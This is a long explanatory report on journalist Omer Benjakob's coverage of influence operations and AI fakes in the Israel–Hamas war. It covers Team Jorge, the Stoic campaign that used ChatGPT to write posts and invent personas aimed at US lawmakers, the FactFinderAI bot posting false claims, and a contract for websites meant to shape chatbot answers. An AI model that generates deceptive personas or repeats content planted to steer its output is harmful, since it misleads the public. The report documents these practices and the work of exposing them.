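# Omer Benjakob on AI-generated fakes and disinformation in the Israel–Hamas war

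## Benjakob's work, and the fakes of the war's first months

Omer Benjakob is an investigative journalist at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, where he covers disinformation, cyber and surveillance. Much of his reporting deals with influence operations, organised efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Since October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel and the war in Gaza began, he has written about fake accounts and AI-written propaganda, and about the companies and governments responsible, including the Israeli government.

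Benjakob came to the subject through Wikipedia. His biography at iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, credits him with helping to expose Wikipedia's longest-lived hoax, about an invented death camp, and lists his part in Project Pegasus, an international investigation of spyware. He told Bettoni in an interview in *Reporting surveillance* that he works on a three-person desk at Haaretz. One colleague combs documents and company records, another tracks aircraft, and Benjakob talks to human sources and checks leads with them. Israel's military censor can object to a story on security grounds, and the newspaper can contest the objection. Benjakob treats an objection as a fair sign that the material is true. He also sees nothing wrong with a reporter using a fake account, and he thinks a platform's terms of use have no place in a debate about journalistic ethics.

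### Team Jorge

In the summer of 2022, Benjakob, Gur Megiddo of the Israeli business paper TheMarker and Frédéric Métézeau of Radio France posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. They spread the rumour among arms and consulting middlemen until someone sent them to a man who called himself Jorge. He was Tal Hanan, an Israeli security contractor. Hanan quoted about 6 million euros and demonstrated his services over several video calls and at an office in Modi'in, where the reporters filmed him with hidden cameras. They bought nothing, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. More than 100 journalists from 30 outlets worked on the wider project, which the French non-profit Forbidden Stories coordinated and published in February 2023. Hanan denied "any wrong doing".

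His main exhibit was AIMS, a program that held more than 30,000 profiles of invented people, with working accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon, as Andrzejewski (2023) reported in *Team Jorge*. It could also generate posts. Hanan typed in "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby", asked for ten negative tweets and had them in twelve seconds. One lamented the rule of "President Brother Déby". An associate said a single operator could run 300 profiles.

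As a test, the reporters asked for a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu with a large online following, had died. The consortium's journalists themselves traced the accounts that pushed the hashtag to other accounts, and from those to some 20 campaigns on almost every continent. Hanan is the only source for his boast of 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful.

Benjakob concluded that the industry's main product is fake people, with false content second. In an interview with Fossi in *Victory for Hire* (2023), he asked people to stop talking about bots and start thinking about avatars. A bot is an automated account that posts, likes and shares, while an avatar is a fake online person with a name, a picture and a history. Avatars are often present on several platforms and partly run by hand, and Benjakob calls them "cyborgs".

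Platforms can't meet their users, so they check for things that real people tend to have, and an avatar is convincing mostly because it has them too. Its operator gets it a phone number that can receive the confirmation text, a working email account, and an internet address in the country where the person supposedly lives. With these, the avatar passes the checks, and accounts at Amazon or Airbnb then make it look like someone with a life outside politics. In June 2026, Benjakob told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that "Jorge's avatars are realer than my mom." He had explained to Fossi that his mother has no Gmail account.

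When a firm sells fake personas, their posts need not be false or numerous. Benjakob told Fossi about another firm, Percepto, which spent years building "deep avatars", some with reputations as researchers or investigative journalists. Hanan, who was selling such services himself, claimed that one of his avatars had ordered sex toys to the home of a client's rival so that the man's wife would suspect an affair. Neither example shows how often avatars change people's minds.

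Meta's rules draw the line in much the same place. The company uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are, whether or not what they post is true. (Meta and OpenAI both removed accounts belonging to Stoic, an Israeli marketing firm, in 2024.)

Fake people of this kind targeted Israelis during the war. Klempner (2024), in *Exposing How a Post-October 7th Disinformation Network Operates on Israeli Social Media*, identified hundreds of Instagram accounts that closely imitated young Israelis, attacked the government and mourned the end of the country, though in broken Hebrew. Haaretz and FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog that investigates online manipulation, exposed an Iranian network that had been running since 2021. Its operators acquired Israeli and American phone numbers and invented characters to go with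 them, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The number of such accounts is much less certain. Klempner's figure for the whole Instagram network, in the thousands, is an extrapolation. Cyabra's counts of fake accounts are estimates by an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting them.

### Old footage and new images

The fakes that drew most alarm in the first weeks were pictures. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror* (2023) described deepfakes of bloodied, abandoned infants that had drawn millions of views. One image, of a baby in the rubble of Gaza, spread especially widely. In *Deep Fake in Swords of Iron*, a paper from an Israeli security think tank, Ram and Antebi (2023) traced it to placards at demonstrations and the cover of the French newspaper Libération. It was already in use in February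 2023, eight months before the war, so even this AI image was recycled.

Supporters of Israel had AI fakes too. DW's *Fact check* (2023) examined a picture of soldiers carrying Israeli flags through a bombed-out settlement, which a Bulgarian online newspaper had run without labelling it as AI-generated. The flags waved oddly and the ruined buildings looked almost identical. Adobe was selling AI images of the war as stock pictures, and the European Parliament's research service put one on a web page, also without a label.

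Fact-checkers nevertheless spent most of their time on old photographs and videos that people were resharing as new. Tommaso Canetta of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that tracks disinformation in Europe, told DW that there was no "massive use" of AI images and that there were few examples compared with the old material. Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute, had reported on October 19 that the vast majority of what fact-checkers had debunked was real footage from Syria, Turkey or earlier fighting in Gaza. A typical example is a video that supposedly showed Israeli children whom Hamas had locked in a cage. FakeReporter found that the video was already online before October 7, as Brooking, Mashkoor and Malaret (2023) noted in *Distortion by design*, a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

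This was partly because people film wars from every side, so anyone who wants misleading footage has plenty to choose from, as the researcher Mike Caulfield told Poynter. The image generators of 2023 also restricted violent pictures, and their output looked worse than real film. A deepfake of President Biden announcing a military draft drew more than 675,000 views on TikTok, but it was months old and of terrible quality.

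The figures for X are roughly consistent with this. By mid-November the company said it had removed more than 25,000 pieces of AI-generated content. Brooking and colleagues used a commercial social media search tool to estimate that users had made some 342 million English-language posts about the war in its first month. That is about one removal for every 14,000 posts, though X could only remove what it caught.

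Ram and Antebi, by contrast, cited researchers who called the spread of deepfakes in this war unprecedented, but the numbers in their paper don't really support that. They report, for instance, that only a tenth of more than 1,000 videos sent to CBS News were genuine, but the rest include every kind of false or mislabelled video, not just AI fakes. Their better evidence is a single incident in which hackers took over an Israeli woman's WhatsApp account and sent one of her groups a voice message in which she seemed to scream "Kidnappers". It caused panic among the few people who heard it because they knew her. The Israeli company Clarity judged the recording to be, in all likelihood, a deepfake.

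Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, objected to measuring the harm by the number of fakes in circulation. He told DW that two images can "go super viral" and reach hundreds of millions of people. The baby in the rubble partly supports him, since that single image reached street protests and, by Ram and Antebi's account, a national front page. His larger worry was that once people know convincing fakes exist, everything comes into question. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Within days of the attack, people were calling real photographs AI-made.

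A year into the war, DFRLab's *five online takeaways from the ongoing Mideast conflict* (2024) still held that generative AI had not been a factor, because old footage was cheaper and more convincing than glitchy AI output and the best tools cost too much. Those limits reflected the tools of the time and did not last. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reported that a month into the Iran war of 2026, the news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks, a rate it had never seen in such a crisis. Between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. One network of X accounts posting AI content about that war had passed a billion views.

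### Telegram, X, Meta and TikTok

In 2023, how far a fake spread depended more on where someone posted it than on how they made it. *Distortion by design*, a DFRLab study, gives the fullest account of this, covering roughly the first ten weeks of the war. The study discloses that Meta has funded DFRLab, but it is still quite critical of the company.

Telegram barely moderated content. Hamas's armed wing announced the attack on its channel there at 7:14 in the morning, and within days the channel had more than 600,000 subscribers. Hamas and allied groups published nearly 6,000 posts in 72 hours. Telegram took its first notable step on October 23, when it restricted some Hamas-aligned channels, probably under pressure from Apple's and Google's app stores. Pavel Durov, its chief executive, argued that people see only the channels they choose to follow, so Telegram could hardly amplify propaganda.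 Brooking and colleagues answered that a channel lets its owner broadcast to a mass audience without reply, and that others then spread the material elsewhere. Many of the war's most viral images first appeared on Telegram. ISD's *Conflict amplified Disinformation and Hate in the Israel Hamas War* (2025), a study of British, French and German posts, also found far more disinformation and hate on Telegram than on X, Facebook or Instagram. Durov argued more convincingly that researchers and journalists needed the raw material. Israeli volunteers, for example, used Telegram to publish evidence of the massacres.

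X had the opposite problem because its own design rewarded bad information. Until April 2023, a blue check mark meant that the company had confirmed who owned a notable account. After that, anyone could buy one for $84 a year and also be ranked higher in search results and replies. A paying account could now look like a news outlet and rank above real ones. From July, X also shared advertising revenue with paying accounts that drew enough views, so posting more could earn an account more. One popular war account, OSINTdefender, posted 1,937 times in the two weeks after the attack, mixing fact with unsupported guesses.

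The company NewsGuard examined the 250 false or unsubstantiated claims that drew the most engagement in the war's first week and traced 74 percent of them to paid, "verified" accounts. Researchers at the University of Washington found that, over the first days of the war, posts from seven big news aggregators, all with paid accounts, outperformed those of the most popular news organisations by a factor of nearly twenty.

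X relied on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and vote on. Bloomberg found that a typical note took around seven hours to appear, by which time a false post had already done most of its spreading. X had also ended the free data access that researchers once used to study the platform, and the top paid tier now cost up to $210,000 a month.

The loudest complaint about Meta was that its moderators removed too much, and from one side. Its software estimates how likely a comment is to be hostile and normally hides it if the estimate is at least 80 percent. After October 7, according to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, Meta cut the threshold to 40 percent for much of the Middle East and 25 percent for the Palestinian territories, so it could hide comments that the software rated as more likely harmless than hostile. Meta was scanning Arabic automatically,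 but it had too little data to run its Hebrew system until later in October. Instagram suspended the Gaza journalist Motaz Azaiza's account and then his backup account. Meta denied suppressing anyone deliberately and blamed bugs for some of the problems, but consultants it hired after the fighting of 2021 had already told it that it over-policed Arabic and under-policed Hebrew.

Israelis had grievances against Meta as well. In at least four cases, Hamas used victims' social media accounts to broadcast the attack. Ram and Antebi, who focus on hasbara (Hebrew for "explaining"), Israel's official and voluntary public diplomacy, complained that platforms respond to the number of reports a post receives, which favours the far more numerous pro-Palestinian users. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the results of Israel's official requests. Israel's state prosecutor sent Meta nearly 5,700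 takedown requests in the first weeks, and said that platforms had granted 94 percent of all its requests. Brooking told Hendrix (2024), in *Evaluating Social Media's Role in the Israel-Hamas War*, that he had also seen nearly a dozen volunteer Israeli systems for mass reporting or promoting posts, and that Palestinians had nothing comparable.

TikTok removed graphic footage far more readily than the other platforms. In October it took down more than 925,000 videos from the region for breaking its rules. It removed documentary material along with propaganda, while misinformation stayed up in the form of commentary. Users could also make money from partisanship on the app. In its "live matches", one user might appear draped in an Israeli flag and another in a Palestinian one, while viewers spent real money to make their side win.

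American politicians accused TikTok of steering young people against Israel, and some said it was doing so on China's behalf. Brooking and colleagues could not confirm any bias across the platform and found no adequate evidence of Chinese direction. DFRLab later counted 20 times more pro-Palestinian than pro-Israeli content over the war's first four months, but it was counting what users made, which doesn't show whether the algorithm favored one side. Outsiders could not easily check this, and after the criticism TikTok restricted the tools they had used to track which videos were popular.

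## The covert campaign aimed at American lawmakers

On January 16, 2024, Haaretz reported that Israel had bought its first system for running mass influence campaigns online. The system combined existing tools from business and politics. According to the passages that The Palestine Chronicle (2024) quoted, one tool mapped online audiences, another built websites and wrote content for particular groups, and a third monitored social media and messaging apps. The Libertarian Institute's *Israel Buys Tech for Mass Influence Operations* (2024) noted that Israel bought the tools through intermediaries because it feared that using such a system would reflect badly on it.

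Haaretz's sources said Israel had suffered a "clear loss" to Hamas online. They described a "hate machine" that spread Hamas propaganda and denied the October 7 massacre, and they wanted a way to answer it. The Prime Minister's Office denied the story and said that "Israel conducts its substantial international hasbara efforts openly."

Haaretz also reported that the system's first campaign was already running and was neither in Hebrew nor about the war, but the newspaper didn't identify the campaign. A little over two weeks later, the disinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones began posting about a network of fake accounts that pushed Israeli talking points on X.

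### How the network worked

Jones noticed that the accounts used stolen profile pictures and that most had been created on the same day. DFRLab followed in mid-February with *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA*, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. FakeReporter then took up Jones's lead and published its findings on March 19 in *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024). Benjakob (2024) covered the findings in Haaretz the same day in *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA*, which reported more than 500 avatars on X, Facebook and Instagram.

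The avatars served three invented outlets. Non-Agenda posed as a liberal news site, UnFold Magazine covered Israel and the Jewish world, and The Moral Alliance, which had social media pages but apparently no website, celebrated Western values. Together they had over 40,000 followers. They copied most of their articles from real outlets such as CNN and The Guardian. They also ran items on climate change and the Oscars, which the researchers believed were meant to attract readers who would later see the pro-Israel material.

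In late January the network turned to UNRWA. An Israeli intelligence dossier had alleged that at least a dozen of the agency's employees took part in the October 7 attack and that a tenth of its Gaza staff had ties to Hamas. On January 30 all three outlets posted the same screenshot of a Wall Street Journal article about the dossier. Avatars then left comments such as "Have you seen this?" on American politicians' pages, with a link to one of the outlets. DFRLab found that on February 1 more than 80 accounts posted the same sentence about UNRWA over 250 times. Three of the accounts posted it within one minute, in replies to Representative Ritchie Torres, Senator Jeff Merkley and the journalist Mehdi Hasan.

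Torres, a pro-Israel Democrat from the Bronx, received the most comments. FakeReporter calculated that 85 percent of the politicians the network targeted on X were Democrats, and that 90 percent of those Democrats were Black. It had checked only 56 percent of the accounts the network tagged, so the exact shares could change, but the pattern is too lopsided to be a sampling accident. Benjakob interpreted the pattern as an attempt to counter Black Democrats' support for Palestinians.

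The avatars were often carelessly made. "David Taylor" introduced himself on X with the words "As a middle-aged Jewish American male, I stand against human rights violations", and went on to reject Hamas, but his profile picture shows a young Black man. "Butler Juan" claimed to be a middle-aged white American man, but his picture shows a person of colour. "Aaliyah Martinez Paul" claimed to be a man, but the profile picture shows a woman.

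Most likely, someone produced these introductions in bulk from a list of ages, ethnicities and sexes, then added names and pictures from other lists without checking that they matched. The usernames support this explanation. FakeReporter found five accounts under the name Keisha Thompson, with handles such as RogersDavi97452. A reader who saw only Taylor's comment under a congressman's post would have seen a more or less Jewish name and a reasonable-sounding opinion, but anyone who clicked on the profile would have seen that the details didn't match.

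Benjakob called these accounts avatars, the term he had used for Team Jorge's personas, but by his own distinction many were closer to bots. One posted the same reply 28 times in a day. Later, in June, Haaretz described the avatars Israel had set out to acquire as relatively sophisticated. If these accounts are the ones it acquired, that description overstated their sophistication.

### From the accounts to Stoic

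Shared creation dates were the first sign that one party controlled the accounts. Of the core accounts on X, 225 were created in September 2023, 85 percent of them on September 25. UnFold Magazine's X account was created the same day. DFRLab found that 111 of the 114 accounts in its own smaller set were created on September 25 or 28.

All of this happened before the war, which is odd for a campaign that the war prompted. The operators may have bought existing accounts from a dealer. Meta later concluded that they had probably got replacement accounts from "account farms", businesses that open accounts in bulk for sale. Some of the network's helpers mostly promoted cryptocurrency or a Thai gambling game, so they were probably for hire.

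The websites of Non-Agenda and UnFold had at one time used the same IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. They also carried the same Google tag, a piece of code that a site's owner installs to measure visitors. These details linked the two sites but didn't show who ran them. Benjakob wrote in March that social media analysis alone could not identify the operators or their funders.

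The operators continued after the March reports and became easier to trace. On April 22 and 23, Non-Agenda, UnFold and several avatars started promoting The Good Samaritan, a site with a map that marked American universities green or red according to how safe they supposedly were for Jewish students. FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network New Findings* (2024) describes how its researchers found the name "Moral Alliances" in the site's hidden description, then searched for sentences from the site and found another address, moralalliance.co. Four more websites shared that address's IP address: United Citizens for Canada, Arab Slave Trade, Serenity Now and The Human Fellowship.

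Unrelated sites can share a server, so the address alone would not have proved a connection. But The Human Fellowship's text mentioned The Moral Alliance in a few places, apparently by mistake, and the operators had also left their source code exposed. The researchers found a reference in that code to an account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The username closely resembled the name of Stoic's co-founder and chief technology officer. Public code in the account was labeled "stoico_back" and "farm_back". The first label matches Stoic's web address, stoi.co, and the code under the second was a basic tool for creating and managing social media accounts. Both sets of code disappeared from public view after FakeReporter documented them.

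Meta had published Stoic's name on May 29 and OpenAI on May 30, a week before the second FakeReporter report, so FakeReporter's researchers knew where to look. The code is still separate evidence from whatever the two companies saw on their own systems, and it leads to the same firm.

### The ministry

Neither company named a client. The New York Times identified one on June 5, in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024) reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War*. Four current and former members of Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which deals with Jewish communities abroad, told the newspaper that the ministry had commissioned the campaign. The Times also saw documents, including a message that put the budget at about $2 million. It traced the effort to October 2023, when Israeli technology firms were invited to become "digital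 soldiers" and people from several ministries met volunteers in Tel Aviv.

Haaretz published its own story about an hour later, according to *Israeli Government Funded Covert Influence Campaign Targeting US Lawmakers* (Carver, 2024). The Haaretz story, *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (Benjakob, 2024), also named the ministry as the client and Stoic as the operator. Benjakob's sources said the ministry wanted someone else to carry out the work because exposure could cause a crisis for Israel. One candidate was Voices of Israel, an advocacy organisation that had received half its original funding from the state. It didn't get the job and denied any knowledge of the campaign.

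In *J'lem pans 'NYT' story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress*, a ministry spokesman told JNS that the ministry "does not engage in disinformation campaigns" and had no connection with Stoic. The minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers, according to Huo (2024), in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*. Stoic would not comment, but a source inside the ministry told Haaretz that, in general, the ministry funds unofficial campaigns as well as official ones.

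The case against the ministry is strong, but it rests on a different kind of evidence from the case against Stoic. It depends on unnamed officials and on documents that the Times describes, and the two newspapers may have shared some sources. Nothing in the code or the account data points to a government office. But the officials came from the ministry itself, and the denial doesn't explain who else would have paid an Israeli marketing firm to defend the war to Black members of Congress.

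Some of the accounts' posts had nothing to do with the war, and Stoic may have had other clients. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes Hebrew posts praising the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and English comments attacking India's ruling party during an election. Accounts that had posted about Canada sometimes switched to posting about India or the Histadrut.

It is also unclear whether Stoic's campaign ran on the system that Haaretz described in January. The components seem similar. Benjakob reported that Stoic had software for profiling audiences and tailoring content to them, and a platform called Ma'acher that could create fake accounts in bulk and run them on several networks at once. His June account also mentioned the purchase alongside the decision to run covert campaigns. But Haaretz had said in January that the first campaign was not about the war, and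 by then the avatars in Stoic's campaign had been condemning Hamas for two months.

Experts told the Times that this was the first documented case of the Israeli government organising a campaign to influence the American government, but the idea was older. Huo recalled that in 2009 an Israeli foreign ministry official had told a newspaper that the ministry was hiring people to post in foreign languages without having to identify themselves as working for Israel. The official gave influencing Americans as an example.

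Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation and said the campaign had done "strategic damage" to Israel in wartime. More than two dozen American organisations later asked the Biden administration to investigate too, according to Common Dreams.

### What the AI did

OpenAI had the best view of this because it could see what the operators asked its models to do. The operators used the models to write web articles and social media comments, and to invent personas and short biographies from variables such as age, gender and location. David Taylor's introductory tweet suggests roughly the same method, although OpenAI didn't link it to its models. The models refused when the operators asked for personal information about Israelis who had commented on the Histadrut.

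The rest of the work was more old-fashioned. Much of the outlets' content was copied outright, probably by software, and Arab Slave Trade's came largely from Wikipedia. In March FakeReporter found only two "original" articles on UnFold's website. The early accounts mostly used stock photographs as profile pictures. DFRLab found them in 108 of the 114 profiles it examined, and three accounts used a picture of the same dead Broadway actor. Many accounts used realistic portraits made by generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of AI. Anyone can download such portraits, yet two accounts with the same face sometimes replied to the same post.

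People also had to maintain the network. Meta's investigators found in *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) that the company's automated systems were disabling many of the accounts before anyone there had begun to investigate, and that the operators kept adding others, including some they had taken over from their owners. The operators routed their traffic through North American servers to hide their location and appear to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

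The Times reported that ChatGPT generated many of the posts, but nobody has published a figure for how many. FakeReporter's X sample alone contains 56,153 tweets. A language model can word the same message in many ways, which should make a network harder to spot, but these operators made little use of that. Their favourite line about UNRWA came in versions beginning "Disturbingly" or "Shockingly", and dozens of accounts posted it word for word. The other giveaways, such as creation dates and shared servers, had nothing to do with the text. Judging the tools and habits of early 2024, Franklin and colleagues concluded that they had seen no new use of generative AI that stopped Meta from disrupting such networks.

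### Real reports and false ones

In March Benjakob wrote that the campaign was "not pushing out disinformation" but artificially amplifying existing claims and reports. In June he described disinformation about antisemitism on American campuses and content hostile to Muslims. Between the two reports, the campaign changed and researchers also discovered more of it. DFRLab exposed the anti-Muslim Canadian accounts on March 28, nine days after Benjakob's first story, so some of that material was probably online when he wrote that story.

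The March description of the UNRWA posts was also slightly too favorable. The allegations were real news. The UN had ended the contracts of nine employees and opened an investigation, and American officials called the Israeli claims credible. But the dossier's figure of 10 percent was an allegation that the United States had not independently confirmed, and some avatars wrote that reports "confirm" it. All of these comments also misled readers about who was writing them.

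By June, the campaign included much worse material. United Citizens for Canada portrayed Canadian Muslims as a threatening group that wanted to impose sharia law, and FakeReporter found that it had posted an AI-altered video of a Muslim man calling for sharia. The video is the clearest fabrication in the campaign and a deepfake by the definition used here. Serenity Now posed as an anarchist site and told young progressives to oppose a Palestinian state because states are "man-made structures".

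The charge of disinformation about campuses is harder to assess because FakeReporter did not show that any of the Good Samaritan's incident counts were false. Still, the Good Samaritan gave no clear sources for those counts and listed alleged "hate groups" at each university, which is reason enough to distrust it.

People who worked in Israeli public diplomacy defended the campaign to Haaretz. One called it "a factual campaign meant to persuade people and answer dangerous lies" and complained that Facebook and OpenAI were going after the West. "Factual" is a partial defense of the copied news stories, but it doesn't address Meta's rule, which is about fake identities, and it doesn't apply to the Canadian material at all. Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, called the operation "amateurish, irresponsible and anti-democratic". He had asked the Israeli government to act against foreign campaigns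 of this kind and expected it not to run them against its allies.

### How many people it reached

The campaign appears to have reached very few people. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group, and banned Stoic. About 500 accounts had followed the pages and about 2,000 had followed the Instagram profiles, so most of the 40,000 followers that FakeReporter counted were probably on X or were fakes that Meta had already deleted.

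OpenAI named the operation "Zero Zeno", after the founder of Stoic philosophy and the low engagement it attracted. It placed the campaign in the second-lowest of six impact categories, for operations that post on several platforms without significant amplification from outsiders. The company cautioned that its engagement figures were incomplete because many accounts had already gone. After excluding commercial accounts, FakeReporter found that nearly a third of the tags it had checked led to the network's own outlets and avatars, which also suggests limited outside engagement. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a report carried by WFDD that such operations still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

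The campaign targeted a few dozen politicians and the people who read their pages, so follower counts are an imperfect measure of its influence. FakeReporter thought the aim was to make American support for Israel look widespread. A congressional aide skimming the replies could get that impression without following any of the accounts. But the comments often had nothing to do with the posts. When Torres wrote about fire safety in December 2023, an avatar replied with a complaint about Hamas. On Facebook, real users often replied that the comments were propaganda. There is no evidence that any lawmaker changed a position because of the comments.

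DFRLab later found more than 50 other accounts that may have belonged to the same operation. According to DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024), at least twelve promoted The Good Samaritan, and many accused Qatar of buying influence in America. Their main hashtag got 289 mentions in two months. Forty-three of the accounts last posted on May 28. That was the day before Meta's report came out, so the operators may have had some warning, although DFRLab placed the last posts a few days after Meta and OpenAI exposed the network.

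DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* describes a similar network that did better, another set of more than 50 accounts with no known link to Stoic. One account, which posed as a French-born woman in Montreal and used a stolen photograph, drew more than 1.1 million views with a single post. Many of the real users who replied to the network's most popular posts were hostile.

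## Later AI campaigns: a bot, prayer pages and websites written for chatbots

### FactFinderAI

Stoic's operators used language models to write comments, but people managed the accounts. FactFinderAI, a pro-Israel account on X, replied to other users' posts automatically. It described itself as a "neutral voice", according to The New Arab's *Israeli 'propaganda' AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'*, and had about 3,000 followers. In January 2025, Benjakob reported in Haaretz that the bot had started posting against the side it was meant to support.

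Some of its replies were false. Haaretz reported that it denied the murder of an entire Israeli family on October 7, blamed Israel for American plans to ban TikTok, and claimed that released Israeli hostages were still in captivity. Other replies took the opposing side. The bot criticised the Israeli government's official account and sent its followers to a charity that raises money for Palestinians. It also urged Germany to follow Ireland in recognising a Palestinian state, according to the Lebanese news site L'Orient Today. When someone praised the Israeli army's ethnic diversity, the bot called the soldiers "white colonizers in apartheid Israel".

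The bot's instructions aren't public, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the reasons language models make mistakes like these are well understood. A model usually receives the operator's standing instructions followed by the post it has to answer. It composes a reply by producing likely words one after another, based on that text and on patterns in its training data. It doesn't take into account who the operator's allies are unless the operator identifies them. A model instructed to correct false claims about the war may therefore "correct" the Israeli government too, because its instructions call for rebuttals. The reply about the soldiers probably has a similar cause. Much of what people write online about race and the Israeli army is hostile, so a model answering a post on that subject can easily use hostile vocabulary.

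The claim about the hostages may have a simpler explanation. A model has no information about events after its training data ends unless the operator connects it to a news source, but it will still write about those events just as fluently.

Anyone reading the drafts would have stopped the reply about white colonizers, but reading every draft takes time, and such a bot is meant to reply quickly and often without paid staff. In an X post quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Benjakob wrote that "without strong editorial guardrails, AI-driven engagement tactics can backfire". The examples support his conclusion, but they are a selection of the bot's worst replies and don't show how often it went wrong.

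It is not known whether the Israeli state paid for FactFinderAI. Haaretz found that the bot was among the hasbara technologies developed since the war began. The newspaper reported that many of these used AI, though not always to write content, and that some had state support. Ministry documents showed that at least 2 million shekels (roughly $550,000) had gone to AI projects of this kind. Benjakob put Israel's investment in "AI-driven hasbara-tech" since October 7 in the millions. Both figures are small compared with the more than $1 billion that Israel has spent on public diplomacy of all kinds since the attack, according to the Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*. The institute is a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy.

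Automated accounts now operate on a much larger scale. A New York Times investigation, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media.

### Networks aimed at Israelis

Foreign operators also ran campaigns in Hebrew. On December 20, 2023, Haaretz published "Fake Rabbis and AI Bibi", about a foreign network that had spent two years sowing chaos in Israel. ("Bibi" is Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's nickname.) This appears to be the network whose operators had acquired Israeli and American phone numbers for their invented characters. After October 7, the network turned to the war and tried to make Israelis distrust their government's response.

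The headline described the network only as "foreign". Seven weeks later, Microsoft attributed the network's recent activity to a group it calls Storm-1364 and considers a likely Iranian state actor, as the security company Recorded Future (2024) noted. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also linked specific accounts to Iran. Microsoft and the Shin Bet can draw on technical records and intelligence that a newspaper doesn't have, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of Iranian involvement.

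Researchers without such access often can't get that far. ICT's *#WeAreNotSafe*, Klempner's study of the Instagram accounts that posed as young Israelis, traced some of their phone numbers to Jordan and Egypt and found tactics resembling those of earlier Iranian campaigns. Both clues are weak, because anyone can buy a foreign phone number or copy a published tactic. Klempner could not establish where the network came from.

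The hardest case to identify was a set of prayer and cooking pages that appeared on Facebook in 2025. One group copied the name of a popular Israeli cooking forum, "Mothers Cook Together", and gained 13,000 members. Others had titles such as "A Blessing a Day" and "Psalms – A Daily Chapter". The Times of Israel's *'Be suspicious of all the content on your feed'*, which drew on a Haaretz investigation, described the pages as part of a sophisticated foreign influence operation that used AI-generated content to attract conservative and religious Israelis. The operators moved followers into WhatsApp groups, where they collected personal data and could later introduce political messages.

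The political part was a prediction by Intercept, an Israeli company that tracks disinformation for corporate and state clients. Intercept had found Hebrew-language accounts and WhatsApp groups run by people abroad, and believed they were the first stage of a political operation, in which the operators were only gathering an audience.

In December 2025 Haaretz published a different explanation, that the network had been gathering an audience for a religion. *An Apocalyptic Chinese Doomsday Cult Is Using AI to Evangelize Jews* (Benjakob, 2025) reported that researchers at the Israel Internet Association had linked the network to the Church of Almighty God. The church began in China in the early 1990s, and its followers believe that Jesus has returned as a Chinese woman. The Chinese authorities banned it, and thousands of members left the country. Its Israeli network used AI to produce "Torah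 lessons" in Hebrew that were really sermons for the church.

Intercept was right that the operators were abroad and were deceiving people, but it wrongly inferred their purpose from their methods. A government preparing to interfere in an election and a church looking for converts can both begin with a harmless page, copy a name that people trust and move the most interested followers to a private group. The difference only appears later, in what the operators tell those followers. The church's nationality makes the evidence even easier to misread, because signs of Chinese operators would normally suggest the Chinese government, which persecutes the church.

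In 2019 Twitter had already suspended dozens of the church's Hebrew accounts before an Israeli election. BuzzFeed News' *Israel Election* found no false or misleading posts among them and judged that they were clearly not state-linked, given the church's relations with Beijing. In December 2024 the Hungarian news site Telex reported that church members were running many of the Facebook pages that used AI images of Jesus and angels to collect "Amen" comments. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, published an account of the Hungarian findings by a writer who had noticed similar pages in Romania. Burdyak has described the church's AI-generated videos of religious icons in Ukraine.

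Benjakob still called the campaign an influence operation, which is fair because the church hid its role. But under the revised explanation, the campaign was much less of a threat to an election.

Suspecting a political motive was not unreasonable, because other fake pages do have one. FakeReporter identified a Facebook page for supporters of Naama Lazimi, a member of Israel's parliament, as the work of an Iranian agent. Many of the Israelis who had joined didn't know this. Lazimi repeatedly asked Meta to remove the page and alerted Israel's National Cyber Directorate, but it was still running when Ynetnews published *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. In *Fake Israelis, real danger*, Feuer (2026) described a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on networks from Iran, Russia and Qatar that were active before Israel's 2026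 election, and criticised the authorities for ignoring them.

### Parscale's websites

By then Israel was also paying for content aimed mainly at chatbots. In September 2025 its foreign ministry, through the French advertising group Havas, hired Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's campaign manager for the 2020 election. Most of the contract was for ordinary online publicity. At least 80 percent of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the target was 50 million views a month. But Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, reported that under the contract the firm would also create "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

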